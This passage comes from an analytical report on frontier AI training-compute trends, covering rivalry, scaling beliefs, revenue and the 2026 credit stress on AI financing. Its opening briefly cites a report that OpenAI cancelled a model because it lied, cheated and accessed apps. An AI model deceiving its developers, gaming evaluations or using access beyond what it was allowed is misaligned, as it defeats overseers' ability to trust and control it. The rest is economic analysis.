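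The next month, on September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's safety standard. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and that observers expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

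OpenAI had already trained the model when it cancelled the release, so cancelling saved none of the compute. But the frontier series ranks models at release, so it would omit even a record-breaking run if the developer never released the model.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a test of it dated November 17. Neither model has a public compute figure, and the version numbers don't show whether OpenAI carried out a separate large run for each. Developers often produce several models by giving one base model different further training, which is why Epoch counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as a single model. If GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 share a base model, the cancellation delayed OpenAI's next release by a few weeks and had almost no effect on the size of its largest run.

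## How a few firms can produce a steady trend

Frontier training compute grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to mid-2025, while the record passed between OpenAI, Google and xAI. It is tempting to infer from this steadiness that no single firm matters much. The argument has four steps:

1. Frontier training compute has followed a smooth exponential curve.
2. Decisions by a handful of firms would have made the curve irregular.
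3. So many independent actors must have produced it.
4. So no single organisation could change it much.

The curve is less smooth than it looks on a chart, since the main increases in the record between GPT-3 and Grok 4 ranged from 1.1x to 9.2x. A logarithmic scale makes such jumps look small, and a line fitted over several years averages them out. Still, growth over the whole period was steady enough to need an explanation.

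The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a few firms would produce an irregular curve, which is true only if their decisions are erratic. Suppose five equal firms each plan to raise spending by 70% a year, and each typically misses its plan by 10 percentage points for reasons of its own. Their misses partly cancel, so growth in their total spending typically misses by only 4.5 points (10/√5). If a thousand firms instead follow a shared signal that typically swings by 30 points, growth in their total spending also swings by 30 points, so their curve is less steady than that of the five firms.

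Even a few firms will produce a steady total if they all respond to the same slow-moving cause, but correlation alone doesn't make a total smooth.

Scarce supply can also keep growth steady. When one buyer takes fewer chips, others can take more, so the total stays close to what manufacturers can make. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that the extra costs of expanding quickly rise faster than the square of the rate of investment. If they rose exactly with the square, installing hardware in one year would add twice the extra cost of installing it evenly over two, so even a monopolist would expand gradually.

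A smooth trend is evidence for many actors only to the extent that a few firms would be unlikely to produce one. At least four things could have kept a few developers and chip owners making similar decisions: a shared belief in scaling, fear of rivals, growing revenue, and forecasts based on the trend itself.

### A shared belief in scaling laws

A scaling law is a measured relation between the resources used to train a model and its performance. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) describes the usual form, in which a model's error on its training task, the loss L, falls as a power of compute C:

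L ∝ C^(−κ)

If the exponent κ is 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%, whether the starting point is 10²³ or 10²⁵ FLOP. To get the same proportional improvement every year, a developer must multiply its compute by the same factor every year. If several developers believe the law and want steady progress, they will all plan to increase their compute exponentially.

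Some AI firms have explained their investment plans in terms of expected returns. In *Three Observations*, from February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. He added that the economic value of more intelligence rises so steeply that he saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon.

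Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival company, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that companies love scaling because it is "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". He said that research might produce nothing, whereas more data and compute reliably produced a better model, so "everyone started to do the same thing".

A shared belief can also fail for every firm at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that scaling laws have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but that they are observed regularities and may break down beyond the range observed so far. They also predict technical performance, which customers may not pay for. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its improvement was consistent with scaling laws. Sutskever doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform results. If developers came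 to agree with him, they could all slow down within a year or two, and nothing in the smooth earlier curve would have shown that this was coming.

### Rivalry and a payoff table

Several executives have said that underinvesting is the greater danger. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting, and pointed out that data centres have other uses (Kiplinger, *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly would be worse if superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arrived in three years and Meta had planned for five (Lazarus, 2025, *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*).

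Executives have an interest in justifying their budgets, so these statements are weak evidence on their own. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more persuasive because he described the same pressure as a danger. Kiplinger quotes him warning of overextension and saying competition creates "a lot of pressure to push things".

A simple example shows how such fears can keep spending high. Two developers, A and B, each choose between a training programme that costs $20 billion and one that costs $60 billion. If both choose the $20 billion programme, each receives $50 billion in revenue. If only one chooses the $60 billion programme, it receives $80 billion and the other receives $20 billion. If both choose the $60 billion programme, better models attract new customers and each receives $80 billion. The table shows their profits in billions of dollars, with A's first.

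| | B spends low | B spends high |
|---|---|---|
| A spends low | 30, 30 | 0, 20 |
| A spends high | 20, 0 | 20, 20 |

If firm B spends little, firm A earns 30 by also spending little and 20 by spending a lot. If B spends a lot, A earns 20 by matching it and nothing by spending little. B faces the same choice, so each firm does best by matching the other, and the outcome is stable whether both spend little or both spend a lot. Both firms would earn more if both spent little, but once both spend a lot, a firm that cuts its spending alone earns nothing.

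Each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose A thinks B will spend high with probability *p*. High spending earns A 20 whatever B does, while low spending earns 30 × (1 − *p*) on average, so A spends high if *p* is above one-third. In general, the threshold is O/(O + U), where O is the cost of overinvesting when the rival spends low (here 10) and U is the cost of underinvesting when the rival spends high (here 20). If U were nine times O, each firm would keep spending high until it was more than 90% sure that its rival would cut spending.

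Now suppose both firms lower their forecast of the revenue from high spending from $80 billion to $70 billion. High-high is still stable, since it earns each firm $10 billion and cutting alone earns nothing. But the threshold for *p* rises from one-third to two-thirds. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will keep spending heavily, A cuts, and B does the same if it reasons the same way. A 12.5% drop in the forecast then reduces their combined spending from $120 billion to $40 billion. Even if the revenue forecast stayed at $80 billion, a rumour that the rival was about to cut spending could have the same effect if it pushed *p* below one-third.

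This fragility depends on the payoffs. Suppose the market were fixed at $100 billion and the large programme cost only $40 billion. If both firms spent high, each would earn $50 billion in revenue and $10 billion in profit, while a firm that spent low against a high-spending rival would make no profit. If the rival spent low, a firm would make $40 billion by spending high and $30 billion by spending low. Each firm would therefore do better by spending high whatever its rival did, and rumours about the rival wouldn't matter. Outsiders don't know the firms' expected payoffs well enough to say which case is closer to reality.

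In a different model of competition, from *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), a firm whose rivals keep pace always prefers to jump ahead or fall back rather than match them. The compute record looks more like this than like matching, since three of the four main times it changed hands, the new record was more than eight times the old one. Leapfrogging can still produce a steady trend over several years if each firm bases its target on the last record.

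*Power Couple?* (2026), a study of AI growth and renewable energy, finds that competition can reduce a developer's earnings from extra capability, so a dominant developer can have more reason to expand its compute than one with a close rival. If so, a firm might spend more after losing a competitor, although the executives' statements suggest the opposite.

### Revenue that pays for the next run

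A better model attracts more customers, and their payments help fund the compute for the next one. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, made this argument in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026). She reported that revenue had tripled to $20 billion in 2025 and that compute had grown about 3x a year since 2023, according to Neowin's *OpenAI CFO defends spending*. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, called a similar process a "flywheel", according to Futuriom's *Can Google Keep Its Balance with Gigantic Capex?* (2026).

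If a developer spends a fixed share of its revenue on chips, its chip budget triples when its revenue triples. Price-performance improves 1.49x a year, so a developer whose revenue triples in a year can buy about 4.5 times as much computing power as the year before. Compute keeps growing at that rate as long as revenue keeps tripling each year. But the OpenAI figures don't show that revenue growth caused the growth in compute. OpenAI has consistently said that it lacks the compute to serve its users, so a shortage of chips may have limited its revenue.

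Each developer's revenue depends on its own products, so revenue keeps firms' compute growing at a similar pace less reliably than a shared belief does. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But its growth slowed in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's filing to go public.

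The process can also reverse. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's customers can leave at any time. In the short run, these commitments steady spending because Anthropic has to pay even if demand falls. If revenue fell well short for a long time, the company would have to cut other costs or renegotiate, even before its lenders reacted.

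### Forecasts that help to fulfil themselves

Moore's law shows how a published trend can influence the people who produce it. Gordon Moore thought his prediction had become something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", as quoted in van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*. The historian Cyrus Mody argues in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* that even the heads of chip companies had little choice but to follow it, because they believed their competitors and collaborators would. This resembles the situation in the payoff table, with each firm using the published trend to predict what the others will do.

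AI developers have no shared roadmap like the chip industry's, but they have to plan ahead because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build. A planner who expects the largest training run to grow fivefold a year would prepare for a run 29 times as large as today's by the time the site opens. A planner who expects threefold growth would prepare for a run ten times as large. The size of the finished site then limits what the developer can train there. If most planners use the fivefold forecast and can get the money and chips, they help make it true. A widely believed forecast of a slowdown could be self-fulfilling in the same way.

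There is little direct evidence for this in AI. Altman's essay shows that a leading developer planned around continued exponential investment, but he based that plan on expected returns. He might have planned the same growth if nobody had published a trend.

A trend can also look smooth partly because of how people describe it. Ethan Mollick's *Establishing Moore's Law* (2006) shows that Moore's law seemed accurate partly because people kept revising it. In 1965 Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. By the early 1980s the industry was measuring the law by memory chips, which held the most transistors. Epoch has made reasonable choices about training compute that have a similar effect. It fits a lower growth rate after about 2018, leaves out two AlphaGo systems, and measures the current 5x a year on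 language models alone.

### Meta's shift and the spending plans for 2026

Meta is the clearest recent example of a firm joining the race. In mid-2025 it made a $14.3 billion deal with the data company Scale AI to bring in its founder (Fortune, 2025). According to Epoch AI, Meta turned sharply towards frontier AI late that year, when Zuckerberg offered researchers enormous pay packages. Meta also began renting large amounts of computing power from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

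The shift continued in 2026. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reported that Meta would move money from its virtual-reality business to AI and create a new class of stock to help fund its AI work. In October, Meta released Muse Wonder, which Gerut calls the company's first frontier model.

Meta's change of direction is good evidence that rivalry matters, because the company already had a profitable advertising business and, as Zuckerberg acknowledged, its survival didn't depend on AI succeeding. It also shows how much one company can change, since Meta owned more than a tenth of the world's AI computing power and its leaders redirected much of its effort within months. The decision made the overall trend look more uniform because it brought Meta closer to what its rivals were doing, but a company could decide to withdraw just as quickly.

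The largest spenders also raised their plans for 2026 at similar times. On the same day in April, Alphabet raised its 2026 capex range from $175–185 billion to $180–190 billion (Sherwood News, *A tale of two capex increases*) and Meta raised its range from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion (Fortune, 2026). Both later raised the bottom of their ranges again. Gerut cites an analyst's forecast that industry capex will rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027.

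After the April announcements, one of the two firms' stocks rose and the other fell. In July, Alphabet's shares dropped more than 6% the day after it raised its spending limit to $205 billion, but in October its president, Ruth Porat, still said that spending would "increase significantly" in 2027 (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*). Investors can also push for more spending. Semafor reported that Tesla's shareholders worried it was spending too little on AI.

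The timing is consistent with imitation but doesn't prove it, because these companies all report results within days of each other, see the same demand and buy from the same suppliers. More expensive memory chips, for example, would raise every company's budget even if none of them copied the others. There is more specific evidence of rivalry at Google, where Pichai acknowledged in 2026 that the company needed a more capable base model to catch up with its competitors, according to The Decoder. The same report says that Gemini's next leap depends on much larger base models.

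### Signs of unsteadiness

The supply of new computing power has grown much less evenly than training compute. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6x a year in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5x a year since 2024, a slowdown of almost half on a log scale. Nvidia's AI revenue more than quadrupled in 2023 and has since grown about 70% a year.

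The 2023 surge followed OpenAI's releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. These products made many other companies want to spend more, as if firms in the payoff table had moved from low-low to high-high. OpenAI's share of purchases would badly understate its effect on the total, because most of that effect came through other firms' reactions.

Spending by the largest firms has also grown unevenly, and faster since the start of 2025. The quarterly capex of the six largest spenders has risen sevenfold since the end of 2022, an average of about 1.7x a year. Klein's figures show a threefold rise since the start of 2025 alone, which implies growth of roughly 1.5x a year before 2025 and 2x a year afterwards.

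Growth in new capacity slowed sharply while capex growth sped up, yet neither change is visible in the fivefold training trend. One likely reason is that developers could take a larger share of the world's chips, or train for longer, when overall supply grew more slowly. The training curve may therefore be smooth in large part because a few developers had room to make these adjustments.

Expectations were mixed again by late 2026. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that analysts had started to trim their AI spending forecasts, even as companies that rent out chips reported customers lined up for years.

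### Demand as the driver

A rival explanation is that customers want AI and serving them is profitable, so some firm will always build the capacity, and it hardly matters which one. Demand would then be a "stubborn" cause in Hume's sense, one that acts on any profit-seeking company.

Plenty of evidence points to strong demand. Tom's Hardware reported that Google's cloud business had $155 billion in unfilled orders in the third quarter of 2025 and added more than $100 billion within a few months. A year later, Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled and revenue at Microsoft's Azure was growing 48% a year, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reported. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. If one cloud company cut back in such a market, others would have good reason to serve its customers.

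Porat has used the shortage to answer predictions that the boom will destroy capital as cheaper Chinese models take market share. She called it "illogical" to accept that strong demand has left Google short of capacity but doubt that it can earn a return. A shortage shows only that customers want more at the current price, which may not cover the cost of the chips over their lifetime and may fall once new data centres open.

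Much of the demand also comes from the same few firms. Anthropic's suppliers count its $800 billion in commitments as future sales, but those commitments depend on Anthropic's plans and funding. If Anthropic scaled back its plans, its cloud providers would face less competition from it but also get fewer orders. Millions of people use ChatGPT and Claude, but their demand reaches chip suppliers largely through decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic.

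Timing is another problem for the view that demand drove the trend. OpenAI trained GPT-3 and GPT-4 before it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had little revenue at the time to justify them. Its leaders and backers were paying for a market they expected, and a different group might well have declined to do so. Demand explains the growth of data centres since 2023 much better than it explains the first few years of the training trend.

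Demand for computing power also doesn't determine how much of it goes into record training runs. Amazon's planned capex for 2026 is more than one and a half times Meta's, but Klein notes that Amazon has chosen to focus on selling capacity to others. If OpenAI and Google had made the same choice, customers might have paid for just as many data centres, but the largest training runs could have been much smaller.

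## What a financing shock does to compute growth

Someone has to pay for chips and buildings before a large training run can start, whatever the developer believes about scaling. If lenders and investors lost confidence in AI, several companies might have to slow down at once, so a financing shock could easily become a common shock. Credit markets came under heavy strain in October 2026, and the weeks since give some evidence of how far such a shock spreads.

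### From profits and loans to training runs

The largest companies paid for the early part of the boom out of operating profit, the money their existing businesses earn. *Analysis-Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* (Masoni, 2026) reported in July that they were relying more on outside finance, and quoted an investor who thought capex was using up almost all their cash flow. A company with negative free cash flow (the cash its operations bring in minus its capex) has to spend savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building. Oracle's free cash flow had turned negative by July, according to 赵 in *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*.

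A company that sells shares never has to repay the buyers. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion this way when it went public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A company that sells unsecured bonds must repay them, and if it can't, the bondholders have no claim on particular chips or buildings. A secured loan gives lenders that claim, so it usually costs less. Banks and investment funds both make many of these loans, and the funds' lending is called private credit.

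Developers can also lease chips that someone else has borrowed to buy. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a June plan for the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to raise about $36 billion for a new company that would buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would support the chips' resale value to protect the lenders who would be repaid first.

In December, CoreWeave arranged a six-year, $4.3 billion loan to buy Nvidia chips for Meta, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026). CoreWeave installs the chips and repays the lenders with what Meta pays to use them, so the lenders are relying mainly on Meta's advertising profits. A week earlier, *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* (Ehsan, 2026) had put the expected interest rate at about 7%. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds were yielding around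 16% in November.

The bonds that pay for data-centre buildings show the value of a strong company's name even more clearly. In *Coreweave是否会引爆美国垃圾债市场？*, 董 cites Morgan Stanley's figures on 20 such bonds, worth $45.6 billion in total. A separate company issued each bond for a single project and repays it from one tenant's rent. The table gives the average spread in late September, which is the extra interest investors demanded over safe government debt.

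| Who backs the rent | Average spread |
|---|---|
| Amazon, as tenant | about 1.5 percentage points |
| Google, as guarantor for the neocloud Fluidstack | about 1.95 points |
| CoreWeave, as tenant | about 4 points |

On a $1 billion bond, the difference between Google's guarantee and CoreWeave's promise is about $20 million a year. A guarantee lets Google increase the supply of data centres without spending anything at first, but Google has to pay if Fluidstack can't. Google therefore influences more construction than its own capex pays for.

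A higher interest rate reduces the number of chips a neocloud can buy, but by far less than losing access to loans altogether would. Suppose a neocloud borrows $10 billion and repays it in five equal yearly instalments. Each instalment is $2.44 billion at 7% interest and $3.05 billion at 16%. If its customer's payments cover only $2.44 billion a year, it can borrow about $8 billion at the higher rate, a fifth less.

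Lenders also have to consider what happens when a loan outlasts the customer contracts behind it. CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan in August that runs for about five years, but the contracts behind it average about three (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). For roughly the last two years, repayment depends on what customers will then pay to use older chips.

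### Why cuts appear late

A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so the sites that open in late 2026 mostly reflect financing decisions from 2024. If a lender turned down a new site in October 2026, the loss of capacity would begin around the end of 2028. The loss could take until 2029 to affect the training record, because a developer also needs months to train and release a model.

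Investors already charge more to finance sites that are further from completion. Applied Digital and Galaxy Digital, two data-centre owners, both issued bonds that depend on rent from CoreWeave. Applied Digital was due to finish its site by the end of October 2026, and its bond had a spread of 2.18 percentage points. Galaxy's site in Texas won't be complete until March 2028, and its bond had a spread of 5.59 points. A credit squeeze therefore does the most harm to the sites furthest from completion. Developers can still plan their 2027 training runs around data centres that already have funding.

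Some cuts to new capacity would appear within months, because a company that already has a building and a power connection can postpone its chip orders. Capex includes both spending that companies can change quickly and payments for projects approved long before, so it can keep rising for a while after companies stop approving new sites.

### How long a lost year of growth takes to recover

Suppose a shock removes a fraction *f* of one year's additions to computing power, and growth then resumes at the recent rate of 2.5x a year from the lower level. As with the loss of a contributor, additions will run behind their old path by

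delay in years = ln(1/(1 − *f*)) / ln 2.5

If *f* is a quarter, the delay is 0.288/0.916 ≈ 0.31 years, or about four months. If *f* is a half, it is 0.693/0.916 ≈ 0.76 years, or about nine months.

Total capacity falls behind more slowly, because the older chips keep running. When additions grow 2.5x a year and nobody retires any chips, the latest year's additions make up 60% of the total. Losing a quarter of them lowers the total by 15%, a delay of about two months. If additions stay a quarter below the old path, the delay approaches four months over the following years. If additions return to the old path the next year, the delay shrinks to less than a month.

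A lasting fall in the growth rate, by contrast, makes the delay longer every year. If growth falls from 2.5x to *g*, the delay after *t* years is *t* × (1 − ln *g* / ln 2.5).

| Shock to yearly additions | Delay after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of one year's additions lost | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| Half of one year's additions lost | 9 months | 9 months | 9 months |
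| Growth falls to 2x a year | 3 months | 9 months | 15 months |
| Growth falls to 1.5x a year | 7 months | 20 months | 33 months |

Three years of growth at 2x instead of 2.5x would reduce compute by as much as losing half of a single year's additions, although the slowdown would look much less dramatic in the news.

UBS forecast in July that hyperscalers' capex would rise 76% in 2026 to $673 billion, then 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028. If AI's share of capex stays constant and price-performance keeps improving 1.49x a year, compute additions would grow about 1.9x in 2027 and 1.6x in 2028. By the end of 2028, they would be about ten months behind a path of 2.5x growth a year. But by October, the four largest spenders already planned to exceed UBS's 2026 figure. The analyst's forecast that Gerut cited has capex rising about 50% in 2027, which would leave additions only about a month behind that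 path at the end of that year.

The same percentage loss delays frontier training less because its compute grows faster. If the compute available for the largest run fell by a quarter and then grew fivefold a year again, the delay would be about two months, or about five months if it fell by half. A developer could also protect its largest run by taking chips away from experiments or customers. That gets harder if the shortage lasts, because the largest runs were already growing faster than the supply of chips.

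### The credit stress of autumn 2026

Warning signs appeared in July. The credit-rating agency S&P lowered Oracle to BBB−, one step above the "junk" category for riskier borrowers. Masoni reported that investors' orders for big technology companies' bonds had fallen from nearly five times the amount on offer in February to less than twice.

Borrowing also slowed. Worldwide debt issuance for AI fell 80%, from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on the Financial Times, the New York Times and Axios. A few very large deals can dominate a single month, so two months are a weak guide to the trend. The timing is more informative, because the drop came before the market panic in October.

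*CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks* (Burns, 2026) reported that the panic began on October 7 with a worldwide sell-off in AI-related securities. Firmus, an Australian neocloud, started marketing its shares that day and abandoned the effort within three days. Elice, a South Korean neocloud, fell 32% on its first day of trading.

CoreWeave's bonds fell furthest. A bond pays fixed amounts, so its yield, the return to a new buyer, rises when its price falls. The yield on one five-year CoreWeave bond rose from 10% in July to 15% in mid-October, according to The Economist, quoted in Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026). By October 20, another was trading at 79 cents on the dollar and yielded almost 16%. A CoreWeave bond yielded more than 16% on November 6, according to *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026).

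*The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that investors also rushed to insure themselves against defaults by CoreWeave and Oracle. In a credit default swap, an investor pays a yearly premium and is compensated if the borrower defaults. *AI燒錢燒出危機？* (黃, 2026) explains how to convert the premium into a probability of default. On October 8, insuring Oracle's debt for five years cost 2.61% of the insured amount per year. Traders usually assume that lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, so the implied risk of default is 2.61%/0.6 = 4.35% a year, or about 20% over five years.

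The same method put CoreWeave's risk of default above 60%. These estimates are probably too high, because the premium includes a reward for bearing risk and rises when many lenders want protection at once.

CoreWeave's secured loans lost much less value. Burns reported prices of about 98 cents on the dollar for one loan and around 99 for two others. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) read seven of the company's loan agreements for *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* and found that the cash from each customer deal first repays that deal's own loan. Unsecured bondholders depend on what is left. Investors apparently trusted CoreWeave's customers more than CoreWeave itself.

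CoreWeave still needed money to meet its existing orders. Deutsche Bank estimated that CoreWeave's operations would bring in about $10 billion over the following year while it spent about $45 billion on capex, leaving a gap of $35 billion. Borrowing half of that at 16% would cost $2.8 billion a year in interest, as much as analysts expected the company to lose in 2026.

SB Energy, a SoftBank company that has contracts mainly with OpenAI, put its stock-market listing on hold before it had completed a data centre. It needs $174 billion for construction. Microsoft pulled out of a British site belonging to the neocloud Nscale, where the electricity grid isn't expected to provide power until the 2030s. According to the Financial Times, cited by Parekh, companies or authorities delayed, withdrew or blocked at least 47 large American data-centre projects in 2026. The count includes projects with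 power shortages or local opposition, so it doesn't measure the damage from credit problems alone.

### What happened after October

The largest spenders did not cut back. They raised their 2026 plans in late October, but this is weak evidence about the shock because most of the year's money was already spent or committed. Alphabet's promise of a further increase in 2027 is stronger evidence because it could still have chosen otherwise. Cheap borrowing helped. Deutsche Bank put short-term rates for Meta, Alphabet, Nvidia and Amazon at about 5% to 5.5%, compared with roughly 8% to 8.5% for long-term debt from Oracle and SpaceX.

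On November 10, CoreWeave ruled out new unsecured bonds through 2027 as long as yields stayed so high. It would instead rely on customer prepayments and on loans secured on individual deals, which can cover 70% to 100% of the capex. It expected to collect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits within three months, in effect borrowing from some of its customers.

Investors then placed more than $8 billion of orders for the $4.3 billion loan for Meta's chips. On December 7 the trading firm Jane Street was buying $3 billion of CoreWeave shares and warrants, and CoreWeave said it had funded its existing contracts through 2027 (Stanciuc, 2026, *CoreWeave says it has funded its AI cloud contracts through 2027*). The prepayments, loan and share sale total about $16 billion, a little under half of Deutsche Bank's estimated gap. CoreWeave also had $15.5 billion available at the end of June,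 though it may have spent some of that since. Its statement covers only existing contracts, so later growth still depends on new customers or cheaper credit.

On December 4 the yearly cost of insuring Oracle's debt reached a record 3.85%, and the company's shares fell 7.8% after reports that OpenAI had missed a revenue goal by nearly 20%, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, a summary of a Reuters article. By the method above, that premium implies a default risk of about 27% over five years. The Guardian, quoted in Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026), reported that OpenAI had struggled to increase its sales since September.

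In the same week, CoreWeave borrowed easily because it had a contract with Meta, while Oracle's creditors worried about its dependence on OpenAI. Lenders seem to have cared as much about a borrower's main customer as about its credit rating. The December shock was also more closely tied to frontier training than the October one, because it started with a leading developer's sales.

### Anthropic's commitments and cash

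Anthropic's October 26 filing to go public gives the most detailed public account of one developer's obligations. News reports gave very different totals for Anthropic's future compute spending, mainly because they counted different contracts.

| Reported total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion in compute contracts, plus $125–150 billion of extra capacity from 2028 to 2031 |
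| up to $750 billion | Kahn | at least $475 billion in cloud purchases, plus chip leases |
| about $800 billion | Mowshowitz | all compute commitments, rounded |
| $895.4 billion | Sean | purchases and leases in the amended filing of November 2 |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | the same, in the amended filing of November 10 |

The lowest total comes from Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. It leaves out $125.2 billion in rent that Anthropic will pay over five years for data centres of its own, which Forlini lists separately. Adding the rent brings the upper figure to $692 billion. Kahn starts from $475 billion in cloud purchases, compared with Forlini's $417 billion. Adding $125 billion in rent and $150 billion for extra capacity gives $750 billion, which is probably how Kahn's total arose. Mowshowitz's rough figure of $800 billion seems to use the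 same broad definition, and rounding or smaller contracts could explain the remaining $50 billion.

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) points out that the November totals are higher still, even though they exclude the extra capacity. Anthropic's plans exceed $1 trillion when that capacity is included.

Most of this money is not due for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30 and $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised $81.3 billion more in November, for a total of about $213 billion, or three times the amount due in those 12 months.

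If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of $17 billion a quarter, the company would take in about $288 billion by the end of 2030. Together with the $213 billion, that would cover the $451.6 billion and leave about $50 billion for salaries and all other costs over more than four years. Anthropic could survive a year or two of flat revenue without much difficulty, but probably not four. If it also had to pay for much of the extra capacity before 2031, the money would run out sooner.

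Compute costs are also growing faster than revenue. In the third quarter they rose 77% from the previous quarter, while revenue rose 47%. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic planned its commitments around a growth scenario it expected to beat about 90% of the time. This protects Anthropic against an ordinary shortfall in growth, but a crisis that hit all of AI would probably push growth below that scenario.

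Anthropic also depends heavily on three cloud companies. It has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. All three have invested in Anthropic, buy its products and compete with it. Anthropic warns investors that the three could prioritize their own compute needs over Anthropic's.

Anthropic could lose some of its funding just when it needed it. Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Broadcom's financing requires less cash in the short run because the interest is added to the debt, but at 9% a year a debt grows by 54% in five years.

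### Whether contracts steady the trend or spread failure

Long-term contracts make a sudden collapse less likely. Google and Amazon can count on Anthropic's minimum payments, and CoreWeave has more than $100 billion in orders, about two-thirds of them from customers with good credit ratings. If a neocloud failed, other companies could rent its chips, as Anthropic rented Colossus 1. The richest companies could also buy the chips that weaker ones can no longer afford.

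Losing the weakest large borrowers would have a small direct effect. CoreWeave and Oracle together owned just under 10% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they account for a similar share of new purchases, and both stopped buying with no one replacing them, yearly additions would fall about six weeks behind.

However, that calculation assumes that each company fails alone. CoreWeave is the only tenant behind seven of the 20 data-centre bonds that Morgan Stanley tracked, with a combined value of $14.1 billion. If CoreWeave stopped paying rent, the owners of those buildings might default too, and lenders would become more cautious about other neoclouds. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned in June that disappointing returns could set off a sudden withdrawal of finance and a long bust.

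OpenAI and Oracle depend on each other in a similar way. Half of Oracle's future revenue depends on OpenAI, which has never made a profit, according to 财联社's *AI信贷市场已现“恐慌迹象”？* (2026). If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle might have to stop building, and OpenAI would then lose capacity it needed in order to recover. Amazon is less exposed, but Anthropic's minimum payments make up 19% of the $578 billion in orders at Amazon's cloud business.

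Contracts can also let customers cancel if suppliers don't deliver. Anthropic can cancel any part of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft fails to deliver, and it can leave a $45 billion agreement with Nscale if a large project in West Virginia falls too far behind schedule. If Nscale couldn't raise the money to build on time, it could therefore lose Anthropic's commitment, which it needs to raise money at all.

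By early December the shock had made borrowing much more expensive for neoclouds and Oracle, but no frontier developer was publicly known to have cut a training run for lack of money. Anthropic raised its record sum six weeks after the October sell-off began. This suggests that the damage was limited to weaker borrowers. However, it is too early to see any effect on sites due in 2028, and developers rarely disclose the size of their training runs.

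A further downgrade of Oracle would be a more serious test. About $117 billion of its bonds are in a leading index of investment-grade debt, and many institutions that hold them would have to sell if the bonds fell to junk status. Oracle would then find it harder to finance sites for OpenAI. Microsoft, Amazon and Google could afford to build replacements, but all three compete with OpenAI and would be free to keep the capacity for themselves.

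## What a policy shock or an agreement does to compute growth

A government order can take effect within hours and slow even a well-funded developer. Its effect on the frontier depends mainly on who remains free to take over the restrained company's customers, chips and staff. The table sorts measures by how many organisations they apply to.

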